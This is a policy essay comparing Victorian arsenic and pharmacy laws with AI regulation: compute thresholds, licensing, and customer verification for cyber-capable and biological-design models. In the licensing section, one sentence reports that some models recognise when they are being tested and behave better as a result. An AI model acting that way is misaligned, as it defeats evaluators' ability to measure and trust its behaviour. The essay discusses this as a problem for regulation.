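*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that a training run of 10^26 calculations would cost about $155 million in early 2024. The computing power that a dollar buys was doubling every 2.1 years, and if that continued, the same run would cost $30 million in 2029. At that rate, the cost would have fallen below the bill's $100 million threshold around the middle of 2025, and new models of the size the bill was aimed at would have been exempt from then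 on. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of calculations in the bill, but it could not have lowered the $100 million threshold.

The bill's supporters wanted the $100 million condition to spare universities and small companies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the cost of training leading models has risen even though computing has become cheaper, because developers use so much more of it. CNAS projected that the leading model of 2026 would cost $1.5 billion. S.B. 1047 would therefore have covered the largest models of each year and stopped covering older sizes once they cost less than $100 million to train. That makes sense if the aim is to watch new and unfamiliar models, but much less if a model trained with 10^26 calculations turns out to be able to help someone build a biological weapon. Such a model would be just as dangerous when it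 cost $30 million to train, and many more people could afford it.

Removing the price condition would not have solved the problem of substitution, because developers also learn to train models more efficiently. CNAS estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance was halving every 8.4 months. By 2028 a model trained with 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold, could match one that needed 10^26 in 2024, and would cost less than $1 million. The 1% line for morphine set in 1908 did not have this problem because the drug's strength stayed the same.

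DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. That was far below the minimum training cost in S.B. 1047, yet V3, which DeepSeek released as an open-weight model, competed with some of the best American models of the time.

An early version of S.B. 1047 also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the threshold. Technology companies objected, and legislators removed the clause in the summer of 2024. One reason Newsom gave for vetoing the bill was that it left out smaller, specialised models, which he warned could prove just as dangerous. The chemists' reading of the opium rules in 1869 had a similar effect. In both cases an industry helped to narrow what the law covered, and weaker or smaller products escaped it.

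Training compute is harder to check than the morphine in a bottle, which chemists could test for. It leaves no reliable trace in the finished model, so regulators depend on the developer's own records. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out that there was still no standard method of counting compute. It identified only one published set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. Whoever decides which experiments and later adjustments count can move a model above or below the legal threshold.

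### The thresholds in force

California's S.B. 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations and dropped the price condition. The AI Act set its main threshold ten times lower. Both laws were in force in late 2026.

| | S.B. 1047 | S.B. 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Money condition | Training cost above $100 million | None for basic duties; yearly revenue above $500 million for stricter ones | None |
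| Who can change the threshold | A state agency, from 2027, for calculations only | The state legislature | The European Commission, unless Parliament or member states object |
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can fine since August 2026 |

CNAS estimated that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. This is about twice the European threshold but only a fifth of the Californian one.

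Both laws have two levels, much like the Schedule of 1868. In California, every developer above the threshold must publish information about its new models and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing the worst risks. Revenue is a better test than the cost of training because it does not fall when chips improve. But a small company with a very capable model would have only the lighter duties, and a model trained more efficiently could stay below 10^26 operations and not be covered at all.

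The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to supply basic documentation. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations count as carrying "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce serious risks and protect them from theft. The Act exempts free open-weight models from some of the paperwork, unless they carry systemic risk. The Victorian exemption for patent medicines had no such limit, and covered even the strongest mixtures.

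The European threshold is likely to cause the opposite problem to S.B. 1047's. On the CNAS figures, the cost of a run of 10^25 calculations would fall from about $15 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2029. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, it will cover more and more models that are well behind the best. That could impose costs on small companies for little benefit, although it would also cover some of the efficient models that are not covered in California.

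### Listing what models can do

The law could instead cover any model with a listed dangerous capability, such as giving expert help with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without human direction. S.B. 53 uses such a list to define the "catastrophic risks" that developers must report on, but not to decide which developers it covers. A list of capabilities would cover small specialised models that a compute threshold would miss, and it would not go out of date as training became cheaper.

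CNAS accepts that harm comes from what a model can do, but argues that nobody can reliably predict this before training. Developers can also add to a model's abilities afterwards through better instructions or by connecting it to other software. The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar point about the systems that companies now build around their models. A law that applied only after a model had failed a test could come too late, especially if the developer had already released the weights. CNAS therefore favours using compute to decide which models to examine more closely, though it accepts that the threshold may need to change. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations because no known model had reached it, not because anyone had shown that models of that size were dangerous.

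The AI Act combines the two approaches. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model does not carry systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Commission to a model. This is better than the 1868 Act, which let a trade body decide whether to propose a poison at all. Designation still depends on somebody noticing the model and on officials being willing to act, just as listing a poison did, and the Privy Council turned down a dozen of those.

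California has given its officials less power. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions in S.B. 53 every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months, so a compute threshold needs a faster procedure. The ten weeks it took to list chloral would be a reasonable standard.

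## Licensing the sellers

A law that lists poisons can also restrict who sells them. The Arsenic Act of 1851 did not limit who could sell arsenic, and grocers went on selling it. If Parliament had restricted sales to chemists, a grocer could have complied by calling himself a chemist, because no law defined the word. Limiting sales to doctors would have had the same flaw, because the official register of doctors began only after the Medical Act of 1858.

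Parliament took another seventeen years to define a chemist and restrict the sale of poisons to people who met the definition. The 1868 licence gave chemists a commercial reason to enforce the law. It also protected them from competition, and historians disagree about how much the public gained.

### The voluntary register of 1852

The Pharmaceutical Society opened a school in 1842 and examined candidates, but nobody had to take the examination. In 1851 Jacob Bell, by then an MP, asked the Commons to make it compulsory, saying that a man who failed could open a shop anyway and "snap his fingers at the examiners". The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Professional business*, a history of the Society, quotes his speech.

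The Pharmacy Act of 1852 only reserved the title "pharmaceutical chemist" for people on the Pharmaceutical Society's register. Anyone could still sell drugs as a "chemist and druggist". Burgess explains that closing the trade would have gone against free-trade principles, and that doctors and apothecaries feared for their own business.

The register was also a poor guide to skill. The Society's existing members went onto it without an examination, and its council then offered the same terms to any chemist already in business who joined the Society. Nearly 800 accepted. During a financial crisis in 1861, the president proposed admitting other established shopkeepers without an examination if they contributed generously. The members refused, but in 1864 the Society created a special, more practical examination for chemists who had been in business for over five years.

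After 1852 the Pharmaceutical Society represented fewer than a third of retail chemists, and some of the others formed the rival United Society of Chemists and Druggists. Customers who knew what "pharmaceutical chemist" meant could look for the title, but it didn't help people who bought laudanum from a grocer.

### Who should examine the sellers?

The poisons bills of 1857 to 1859 failed largely because the Society would accept only a law that included an examination under its own control. Under one version of the 1857 bill, a grocer could have passed the examination while an established chemist failed it. The 1858 version accepted doctors and pharmaceutical chemists automatically, but most chemists were not on the register, and they protested too. In 1866 the Society's president said that "a mere Poison Bill", with rules on records, bottles and storage, would be "only an encumbrance".

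There was a good case for examining sellers. Apprenticeship was the normal way into the trade, and it could teach very little, so a compulsory examination would at least have required apprentices to learn something. The chemist Edward Frankland, who was apprenticed to a druggist in Lancaster in 1840, described the experience as six years of hard labour that taught him nothing except how to tie up parcels neatly. A fellow apprentice once put butter of antimony, which is corrosive, into a medicine in place of antimonial wine, though somebody noticed in time.

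### The Pharmacy Act of 1868

From the end of 1868, only registered people could keep a shop for selling or dispensing the listed poisons. The Act also reserved the titles "chemist" and "druggist" to them. There were several ways onto the registers:

- Pharmaceutical chemists were already registered, and newcomers could still join them by passing the Society's "major" examination.
- Other newcomers had to pass its "minor" examination, which it had previously used for assistants.
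- Assistants with three years' experience could take an easier "modified" examination.
- Anyone who had been in business as a chemist before the Act could register without an examination.

Nobody effectively checked the claims of that last group. Burgess cites the historian S. W. F. Holloway's judgement that anyone running a chemist's shop could get onto the register, even if he had never dispensed a prescription. Charles Hodgson, the druggist whose shop supplied the arsenic for the Bradford sweets, would have been entitled to register if he was still trading. The Act therefore did little at first to improve the competence of shop owners, but its effect grew as older chemists retired.

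The Society ran the examinations. The first draft of the Act gave the government little control over the Society, so the House of Lords added supervision by the Privy Council, which had to approve any regulations the Society made. The drafters also neglected to exempt doctors who dispensed their own medicines, and Parliament had to correct this in 1869.

### Why chemists enforced the Act

Under the 1851 Act, a grocer who sold arsenic without recording the sale harmed no competitor in particular, but after 1868 an unregistered shopkeeper who sold laudanum took customers from every registered chemist nearby. They could easily find out, because he had to sell openly to get any business.

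The Act also let the Society's registrar sue unregistered sellers in the Society's name for a penalty of £5. In March 1893 an MP asked the Home Secretary, H. H. Asquith, to restrain the Society. According to Hansard, Asquith answered that he had "no power to interfere" and that the Treasury decided where the penalties went. The Society's main reward was therefore the trade that its members recovered.

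Some prosecutions had little to do with poison. Burgess lists successful cases against people who called themselves a "photographic chemist", a "botanic chemist", an "analytical chemist" and a "shipping druggist". The Society was protecting the words "chemist" and "druggist", which these people used to describe quite different work. Five reported Scottish cases between 1887 and 1901 name its registrar, Bremridge. Reported cases are a poor guide to the total number of prosecutions, since law reports mostly cover disputes over the meaning of an Act. The MP who questioned Asquith spoke of a "large sum" in penalties but gave no figure.

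In 1890 judges held that Parliament had wanted "one uniform qualification" for everyone who sold poisons, whether they worked for themselves or as assistants. In practice, few assistants were qualified.

Companies did better, because in 1880 the House of Lords ruled against the Society in a case about the London and Provincial Supply Association, which had no pharmacist as a shareholder or manager. The judges held that the word "person" in the Act did not include a company. The Society had weakened its own case by asking Parliament to let a chemist's widow keep his shop open if she employed a registered assistant. If an unqualified widow could own such a shop, there was little reason a company could not. Boots had 10 branches by 1883 and 329 by 1906. The Act thus protected chemists from grocers but not from much larger competitors.

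The Society's inspectors also had no power to enter a shop or demand to see its books, and unqualified people continued to sell opium. Until the 1890s they could legally sell it in patent medicines, which the Act largely exempted.

The campaign that ended this exemption began with doctors. In 1890 Ernest Hart, the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, urged the Treasury Solicitor, who then also acted as public prosecutor, to act against the makers of these medicines. *Regulating quack medicine* (Leeson, King and Fegley, 2019) describes the case that followed. In 1892 the Treasury Solicitor prosecuted J. T. Davenport, a chemist who owned the best-known brand of chlorodyne, for failing to label it "poison". The editor of the Society's journal gave expert evidence, and the prosecution won.

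The Society published the decision as a warning and began to sue shopkeepers. The public prosecutor pursued only really dangerous medicines, but in August 1893, according to Hansard, an MP complained that the Society was still demanding penalties "throughout the Kingdom". A public official could consider whether a medicine was likely to hurt anyone, while the Society had a reason to pursue any unregistered seller, however weak the mixture. Private enforcement produced more cases, though not necessarily against the most dangerous sellers.

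### Deaths from opium

The best evidence that the 1868 Act saved lives comes from the historian Virginia Berridge, who studied the official statistics with Nigel Rawson and wrote *Opium and the People* with the psychiatrist Griffith Edwards. These are the death rates from opium:

| Group | Before or at the Act | Soon after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 6.4 per million (1868) | 4.5 per million (1869) | Back at the old level by 1900 |
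| Children under five | 20.5 per million | 12.7 per million | 6 to 7 per million |

England and Wales had about 22 million people, so the first-year fall was from roughly 140 deaths to 100. Chance would normally change a number of that size by 10 or 15 from one year to the next, so the fall is probably too large to be due to chance, although 1868 may have been an unusually bad year.

The Act introduced labels and registered sellers together, so we can't tell from the figures which was responsible for the fall in opium deaths. Some of the deaths may also have been recorded under another name, because sales of chlorodyne were rising and a coroner might write that instead of opium.

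The fall among children lasted, but it has other possible causes. Chepaitis (1985), in *The Opium of the Children*, credits public investigations and changes in living and working conditions. Parents were also hearing more about the danger of soothing babies with opium, only partly because of the Act. The practice survived the Act. Crane (1989), in *The image and the realities of opium use*, quotes evidence to a parliamentary committee in 1871 that three Manchester druggists supplied 1,260 families a week with opiates. Crane thinks the Act did very little to hamper sales, and this is supported by Berridge and Rawson's estimates, which put consumption at more than 10 pounds per thousand people in 1875, against less than 2 pounds in 1830.

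If deaths among children fell by about two-thirds while the overall rate returned to its old level, the rate among the rest of the population must have risen above that of 1868. This is to be expected from a law that left opium on open sale. A label could warn a mother who did not know that a syrup was dangerous, and a trained chemist might advise her on the dose, but neither would stop an adult who was addicted or suicidal. *Suicides by opium and its derivatives, in England and Wales, 1850—1950* (Clarke, 1985) finds that opium was the most common poison in suicides in the mid-nineteenth century and that its use declined with legal restrictions. Since the overall death rate had returned to its old level by 1900, the stricter laws of the twentieth century probably account for much of that decline.

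### Public protection or monopoly?

The Society has always presented the Act as a safety measure. Johnston, who works for its museum, writes that the Society proposed the new rules to protect the public. The Pharmaceutical Journal accepts that the Society served its members' economic interests, but argues that it built a profession the country came to depend on.

Leeson and colleagues think the real purpose of licensing was to remove competitors. They argue that Victorian medicine was so primitive that a chemist's advice was worth little more than a grocer's, so customers had no reason to pay extra for it. As evidence, they cite the safety bills that chemists had blocked before 1868 and the Act's leniency towards existing chemists. Later, when a genuine patent became the only way for a grocer to sell a medicine containing poison, the Society opposed new patent applications, although a patent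 would have forced the maker to disclose the ingredients.

The strongest support for the view that the Society had motives other than protecting the public is what it did with its new powers. Under the Act, the Society was supposed to make rules for keeping and dispensing poisons. In 1869 its council proposed caution labels, distinctive containers and separate cupboards. Members objected furiously and voted the rules down in 1870 and again in 1871. The Privy Council could approve rules but could not impose them, and a bill to take the decision away from the members failed.

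Leeson and colleagues are less convincing about the value of training. A chemist in 1868 could cure few diseases, but he could learn to tell arsenic from gypsum and how much laudanum would kill a child, neither of which a grocer needed to know. Burgess finds their account too cynical, but still calls it irrational that Parliament let the argument over who controlled the profession delay even simple labels. Berridge (1978), in *Professionalization and narcotics*, similarly treats the restrictions on sale as one result of how the medical professions organised themselves.

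The chemists wanted a monopoly, and having one gave them a reason to enforce a law that probably saved some children. Most of the harm came from letting them decide which rules they would follow themselves.

### Proposals to license AI providers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a licence from a company that broke safety standards. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing scheme run by an independent body. Their bill of September 2025 would have required developers of the largest models to go through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refused. Altman had changed his position by then, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval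 before a release would be disastrous.

Neither the European Union nor California requires a provider to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act makes a provider notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing a compute threshold, and the Commission can later have a dangerous model withdrawn. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers but does not make them apply for a licence.

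China's rules come closest to the Act of 1868. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register the service with the government. More than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. A technical standard requires the company or an outside assessor to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The first category of forbidden content is material that violates "core socialist values". China's system shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services, but also that whoever sets the questions can use them for censorship.

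### Who would examine AI providers

In 1868 the Society's examiners could ask a candidate to identify a drug or state a safe dose, and they knew the right answer. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent test for AI. They can measure whether a model helps with a particular dangerous task, but a good result does not prove that the model is safe in other situations. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result.

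A Victorian chemist who passed the exam once could sell every poison on the list for the rest of his career, because arsenic did not change. An AI provider might release several models a year, each with different abilities. A licence for the company could cover things that change slowly, such as its security and its procedures for reporting accidents, but each important new model would need its own tests. This arrangement is closer to the modern approval of medicines than to the Pharmacy Act.

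Davies and Smakman (2024) draw lessons for AI from the regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions in *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. They argue that regulators and independent bodies should develop the tests, because companies that design their own can game them. The Pharmaceutical Society's refusal to adopt storage rules supports this. But much of the expertise on AI is inside the companies, as knowledge of drugs was inside the Society. Governments have begun to build their own expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models from leading companies before release, under voluntary agreements. A licensing law could make those tests compulsory and let the companies comment on them but not vote on them.

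Davies and Smakman also warn against giving a safety regulator a second duty to promote innovation or growth, which has weakened safety in other industries without much public benefit. The Privy Council had this conflict when it refused to list new poisons because it wanted to encourage trade.

### Large companies

Thousands of chemists were in business in 1868, so restricting poison sales to them still left customers with a choice. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and Davies and Smakman note that a few American companies control most of the computing infrastructure that others depend on. An expensive licence could make these companies' dominance permanent, since a company that spends billions of dollars on computing can easily afford lawyers and tests, while a new competitor may not be able to.

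Lawmakers could avoid two of the mistakes of 1868. They should keep competitors off the examining body, and they should not exempt existing providers, because those companies have the most powerful models and the most users. A compute threshold or a test of capability would spare small companies from licensing if their models pose little risk, though lawmakers would face the same problems of definition as in California's S.B. 1047.

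Competitors could still help with enforcement. AI companies test one another's products and have a commercial reason to report a rival for breaking the rules. In January 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using the output of OpenAI's models to train a competing one. Such complaints need an independent judge, because the company making them stands to gain. The experience of the 1890s suggests that companies should be able to report an unlicensed provider, but a public official should decide whether to prosecute. Rivals would also miss a good deal because, unlike a chemist who could see laudanum on a grocer's shelf, an AI company cannot see how another trains a model or what it uses internally before release.

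### Foreign and open-weight models

The Pharmacy Act could be enforced because sellers had shops in Britain, where the Society could take them to court if they were unregistered. An AI provider can serve British customers from abroad without a British office or employees. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, so that regulators have someone to hold responsible. The requirement works best on companies that want European business customers, because they have sales to lose.

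Open-weight models are harder to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so anyone could copy it, and Microsoft was offering it on its own computers.

A country can require companies within its borders to get a licence before they publish the weights of a powerful model. This could prevent a dangerous release there, but not one elsewhere. The country could also license companies that run large open-weight models for customers, since these companies have premises, bills and paying users. They are the closest equivalent to the Victorian shopkeeper, who also sold a product he had not made. Such a licence would not cover people who run smaller models on their own computers, and the number of useful models they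 can run will grow as developers do more with less computing power.

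## Identifying and recording buyers

The Pharmacy Act of 1868 controlled who could sell poisons, while the earlier Arsenic Act of 1851 made sellers question buyers and keep a record. Banks now follow a similar rule, called "know your customer", and check who customers are before serving them. In 2026 AI companies began to do the same for models that are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

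### Buying two ounces of arsenic

Suppose a woman with rats in her kitchen went to a grocer for two ounces of white arsenic in the autumn of 1851. Under the Act, the grocer had to ask her name, address and occupation and what she wanted the arsenic for. He had to record her answers in a poison register, with the date and the quantity, and they both had to sign the entry before he handed over the packet. If she said she could not sign, he added "cannot write". She also had to be an adult, and he had to mix the arsenic with soot or indigo before selling it.

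If the grocer did not know a buyer, the buyer had to bring a witness who knew them both, and the witness also signed the book. This would rarely have mattered in a village, but in a large town, a newcomer who shared no acquaintance with any shopkeeper could not legally buy arsenic.

Two magistrates could impose a fine of up to £20 on a seller who skipped a step, a buyer who gave false information, or a witness who vouched for someone he did not know. At Taylor's price of a penny to twopence an ounce, the maximum fine was at least 1,200 times what the woman paid for her arsenic. But the Act did not assign anyone to inspect the registers or specify how long shopkeepers had to keep them.

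Lord Carlisle and the doctors and chemists who campaigned for the Act had wanted sellers to deal only with men. Carlisle gave up the idea "owing to the indignant remonstrances of ladies" (quoted in Bartrip).

Most of this procedure was already sixty years old in Ireland. Under the Irish Parliament's Act of 1791, a seller who doubted a customer's name or address could not sell to him until somebody the seller knew confirmed it. The 1851 Act added the purpose of the purchase and the witness's signature to the record. It also made buyers and witnesses liable to the fine, which in Ireland had applied only to sellers.

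### What a register can do

A poison register might deter a buyer, make the seller look closely at the buyer, or provide evidence after a death. A register can do one of these things well and the others badly.

The poison book was probably weakest as a deterrent. Kathryn Harkup, a former chemist who writes about poisons, says in *The Poison Book Transcript* that anyone prepared to kill would also be prepared to lie in a book. She thinks it might have stopped someone who stormed out after a quarrel to buy arsenic, but not someone who had planned a murder.

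Making the seller ask questions was more promising, because he might notice that a customer was upset or had an implausible story. Most chemists said they already asked questions, so the law could make more difference among grocers and oilmen.

The oldest argument for keeping a register was that it provided evidence. In 1837 the coroner for Dorset complained, after a suspicious death, that sellers did not have to record their customers, and so "the ends of justice are too frequently defeated". The Irish Parliament had already provided for using the register as evidence. If arsenic did harm and the seller had since died, any court could accept his book as proof of the sale, once someone had confirmed the buyer's handwriting. The clause presumably covered only dead sellers because a living one could give evidence himself.

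The trial of Madeleine Smith in 1857 shows what a register could prove. Smith, the daughter of a Glasgow architect, was charged with poisoning her lover, Emile L'Angelier, who had threatened to show her letters to her father. In the weeks before he died, she had bought arsenic three times from two druggists and signed their registers in her own name. She told them it was for killing rats, but later said she had wanted it as a face wash. The entries were among the strongest evidence against her, but they also helped her, because the prosecution dated L'Angelier's first illness to a day or two before her earliest recorded purchase. The jury found her not guilty of that first alleged poisoning, and returned the Scottish verdict of "not proven" on a second attempt and on the murder.

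The register had recorded her true name and, by her own account, a false purpose. It could show that she bought arsenic on a certain day, but not what she did with it. Harkup says that in some other cases a recorded purchase persuaded juries to convict people who may have been innocent, and who had bought arsenic for ordinary reasons. A register was also no use when the poison had entered the house another way. Florence Maybrick was tried in 1889 for murdering her husband. Their house had contained a lot of arsenic in medicines and cosmetics, and she had soaked more out of fly-papers.

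### How the Act worked in practice

Bartrip describes only one penalty. Soon after the Act came into force, a druggist in Accrington, Lancashire, was fined £5 for selling uncoloured arsenic to a minor, so the case was not about the register. There are no figures for convictions or for how many shopkeepers kept a register.

Alfred Taylor told a parliamentary committee in 1857 that he believed people often broke the law, but he had never heard of anyone paying a penalty. He still thought the Act had done "some good". Jacob Bell and Theophilus Redwood claimed in their history of pharmacy that arsenic had gone "out of fashion" with criminals, but their Society had supported the Act.

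Taylor changed his mind when he investigated the trade about twelve years after the Act. He called the Act "a dead letter, so far as the public safety is concerned". He found that the better druggists no longer sold arsenic in small quantities and that most of it came from grocers, chandlers, oilmen and village shopkeepers, who ignored the law and sold it uncoloured. In 1879 a public health journal, the *Sanitary Record*, was still writing about "free trade in arsenic". Harkup describes checks in the 1890s in which children and strangers bought arsenic without difficulty.

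Bartrip concludes that the Act might as well never have been passed. He infers this mainly from its narrow terms and the lack of enforcement, because the statistics on poisoning are too poor to show a modest effect. Taylor worked from cases in which somebody had died, so he would not have known about poisoners whom grocers had turned away. But he was well placed to see whether shopkeepers obeyed the Act, and his evidence on that is hard to dismiss.

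Shopkeepers had little reason to fill in the register. It took time and earned them nothing, and a customer who disliked the questions could go to the next shop. The Act may also have encouraged careful sellers to stop selling arsenic, which would have moved customers towards the shops least likely to keep a book. Many chemists had wanted a ban on retail sales, and one of the doctors leading the campaign thought that they would welcome "relief from an onerous responsibility". Taylor did not say why the better druggists had stopped, so this is only a possibility.

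### Too many honest customers

Even a perfectly kept register could not have identified poisoners in advance. If each of the 761 chemists who told the Society they sold arsenic had made two sales a week, their registers would have gained about 79,000 entries a year. Courts tried about 22 accused poisoners a year in the 1840s. If each had bought arsenic once from these chemists, about one entry in 3,600 would have recorded a sale to one of them, and the average chemist would have served one every 35 years.

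Two sales a week is a guess, and undetected murders would raise the proportion of poisoners. But the estimate leaves out grocers' sales and includes poisoners who used something other than arsenic, and correcting for either would lower the proportion. The entries would not have helped much, because guilty and innocent buyers gave the same reason for buying. The statistician William Farr noted in 1840 that people generally asked for arsenic "to kill rats".

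Searching back from a suspicious death to a purchase is much easier. The police have only a few suspects, a few local shops and a few weeks to check, and one signature can matter a great deal.

The same arithmetic applies to AI, on a larger scale. Suppose a billion people use AI models and 10,000 of them intend serious harm. A company's screening program flags 99.9% of the people with bad intentions and clears 99.9% of everyone else. The first column of the table shows the result. The second column shows the same program's result for 100,000 people who have asked for a restricted model, assuming that one in a thousand has bad intentions.

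| | All users | Applicants for a restricted model |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| People with bad intentions | 10,000 | 100 |
| Of those, flagged | 9,990 | About 100 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flagged people who are innocent | 99% | 50% |

A company that acted on the program's results for all its users would accuse about a million innocent people to find 10,000 guilty ones. Screening everyone daily would make this worse, flagging about 30% of innocent users at least once a year if the program's mistakes were random. In practice, the mistakes would fall repeatedly on people whose honest work looks suspicious, such as virologists and computer security staff.

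Screening only the applicants gives a far better result, although the program is no more accurate. The company could have a person review 200 flagged applications, but not a million flagged users.

### OpenAI's verified customers

AI companies have gone furthest with checks of this kind in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". Honest and dishonest users can make this request in the same words, so the company decided to ask who the user was.

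By May the scheme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a request for a program that exploits a known flaw. An ordinary user got a warning or an offer of safer help. A verified security worker got the program, but the model would not run it against a live website. The special model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, would also run it, but its users had to pass stricter checks.

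OpenAI renamed the upper levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often the company's models would carry out requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model carried out 2% of them for a customer with Blue access, while the specialised model that comes with Red access carried out 95%. Deciding who gets Red access has therefore become one of the company's most important safety decisions.

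Applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must prove their identity and make legal declarations about their work. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must show government identification to Persona, an outside company that runs the checks, and OpenAI also looks at signals such as the state of the applicant's device. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Anyone without one returns to ordinary access.

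The security key makes it harder for a thief to take over a verified account and use the model until somebody notices. This danger hardly arose with arsenic, because a thief who stole a packet from a kitchen got only two ounces of poison. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) exempts organisations from using the keys if they can declare that their own login system resists this kind of theft.

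OpenAI also monitors customers after approving them, and can compare their requests with the purpose they stated when they applied. This makes a false declaration riskier than a false entry in a poison register.

The checks can also shut out legitimate users. OpenAI says on its help page that applicants who fail verification cannot try again or appeal, and that support staff cannot change the result. It also says there that it found a fault in its own verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the individuals affected, and told them to reapply with no guarantee of success. A company may run a voluntary scheme this way, but if the law made these checks compulsory, it should entitle people who are refused to a reason and an appeal.

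Checking customers does not prevent harm that a model causes without a customer's involvement. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened during OpenAI's own testing.

### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic was stricter at first. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. Anthropic gave it to a group of large companies and organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that look after important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's attempt that month to get its tools to as many verified defenders as it could.

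Anthropic selected organisations that had a great deal to protect. In June it added about 150 more, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

The difference between the two companies has since narrowed. By November Anthropic was selling a later version, Mythos 5.2, to organisations that passed its checks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use. The public version has safeguards that block or limit its help with dangerous work. Anthropic's identity check now mostly determines which safeguards apply to a customer.

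Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires applicants to describe their security work and declare that they have the required protections in place. Anthropic may refuse an organisation if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, if a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, or if the organisation works mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Individuals can get only the lowest of three levels of access, and the US government helps to review every organisation at the highest level.

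In 2026 the government also intervened more directly, using export controls to make Anthropic suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It later allowed Mythos 5 to return for a set of American organisations. A Victorian Home Secretary could not have recalled arsenic from every household, but a provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers at once, so a mistaken approval is easier to correct than a mistaken sale of poison.

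### Institutions as witnesses

A company with millions of customers cannot know them as a village grocer knew his. The 1851 Act required a witness for sales to strangers, and some Victorians wanted a person of standing to vouch for buyers. In 1848 *The Times* suggested restricting buyers who had no guarantee from someone such as a clergyman or doctor. In 1841 Farr had proposed requiring an employer's certificate to obtain poisons used in industry.

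Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose something close to Farr's certificate for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. They argue that checking what these tools produce is not enough. A screening program can compare a new design with known viruses and toxins, but it will miss a dangerous design that resembles none of them, and nobody can yet reliably predict how harmful a new protein will be. They would therefore check the scientist as well, in three stages:

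1. A university, hospital, company or other research body confirms the scientist's identity and purpose, and applies for access on the scientist's behalf. The provider decides which institutions to trust, and demands more of them for riskier tools.
2. The provider screens the designs that the tool produces. If one resembles a known danger, a person compares it with the scientist's stated purpose. Designs resembling parts of the influenza virus would be normal for someone developing a flu vaccine, but not for someone who had applied to study mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy.
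3. The provider looks for suspicious patterns over months, and a person, not a program, decides whether to withdraw access.

An institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tools could lose access for all its staff. This is a stronger incentive than the £20 fine on a false witness, because a provider can impose it without a court case and losing access would badly hurt a research university. Providers would also share lists of people they had excluded. Victorian shopkeepers had no such arrangement, and when Madeleine Smith bought from two druggists, neither could see the other's register.

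The paper proposes the scheme but reports no trial of it. Feldman and colleagues concede that a hostile government could set up a fake research institute, and that a scientist with a real post could misuse the tools slowly and carefully. The 1851 Act required a witness who knew the buyer personally, but a university's research office may know only that the applicant is on the payroll. Independent researchers would have to find an institution willing to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as a useful warning about the applicant, but it might just as easily mean that the institution did not want the paperwork.

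Computer security companies already act as intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes an arrangement in which firms such as Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare use the restricted models on their customers' behalf. The customer gets a list of flaws or a repaired program, but no access to the model. Anthropic has a similar rule for firms that do security work for others. In the same way, the woman with rats could have hired a rat-catcher and never touched the arsenic. This lets small organisations benefit from a dangerous tool, and the provider has far fewer users to check.

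### Buyers of computing power

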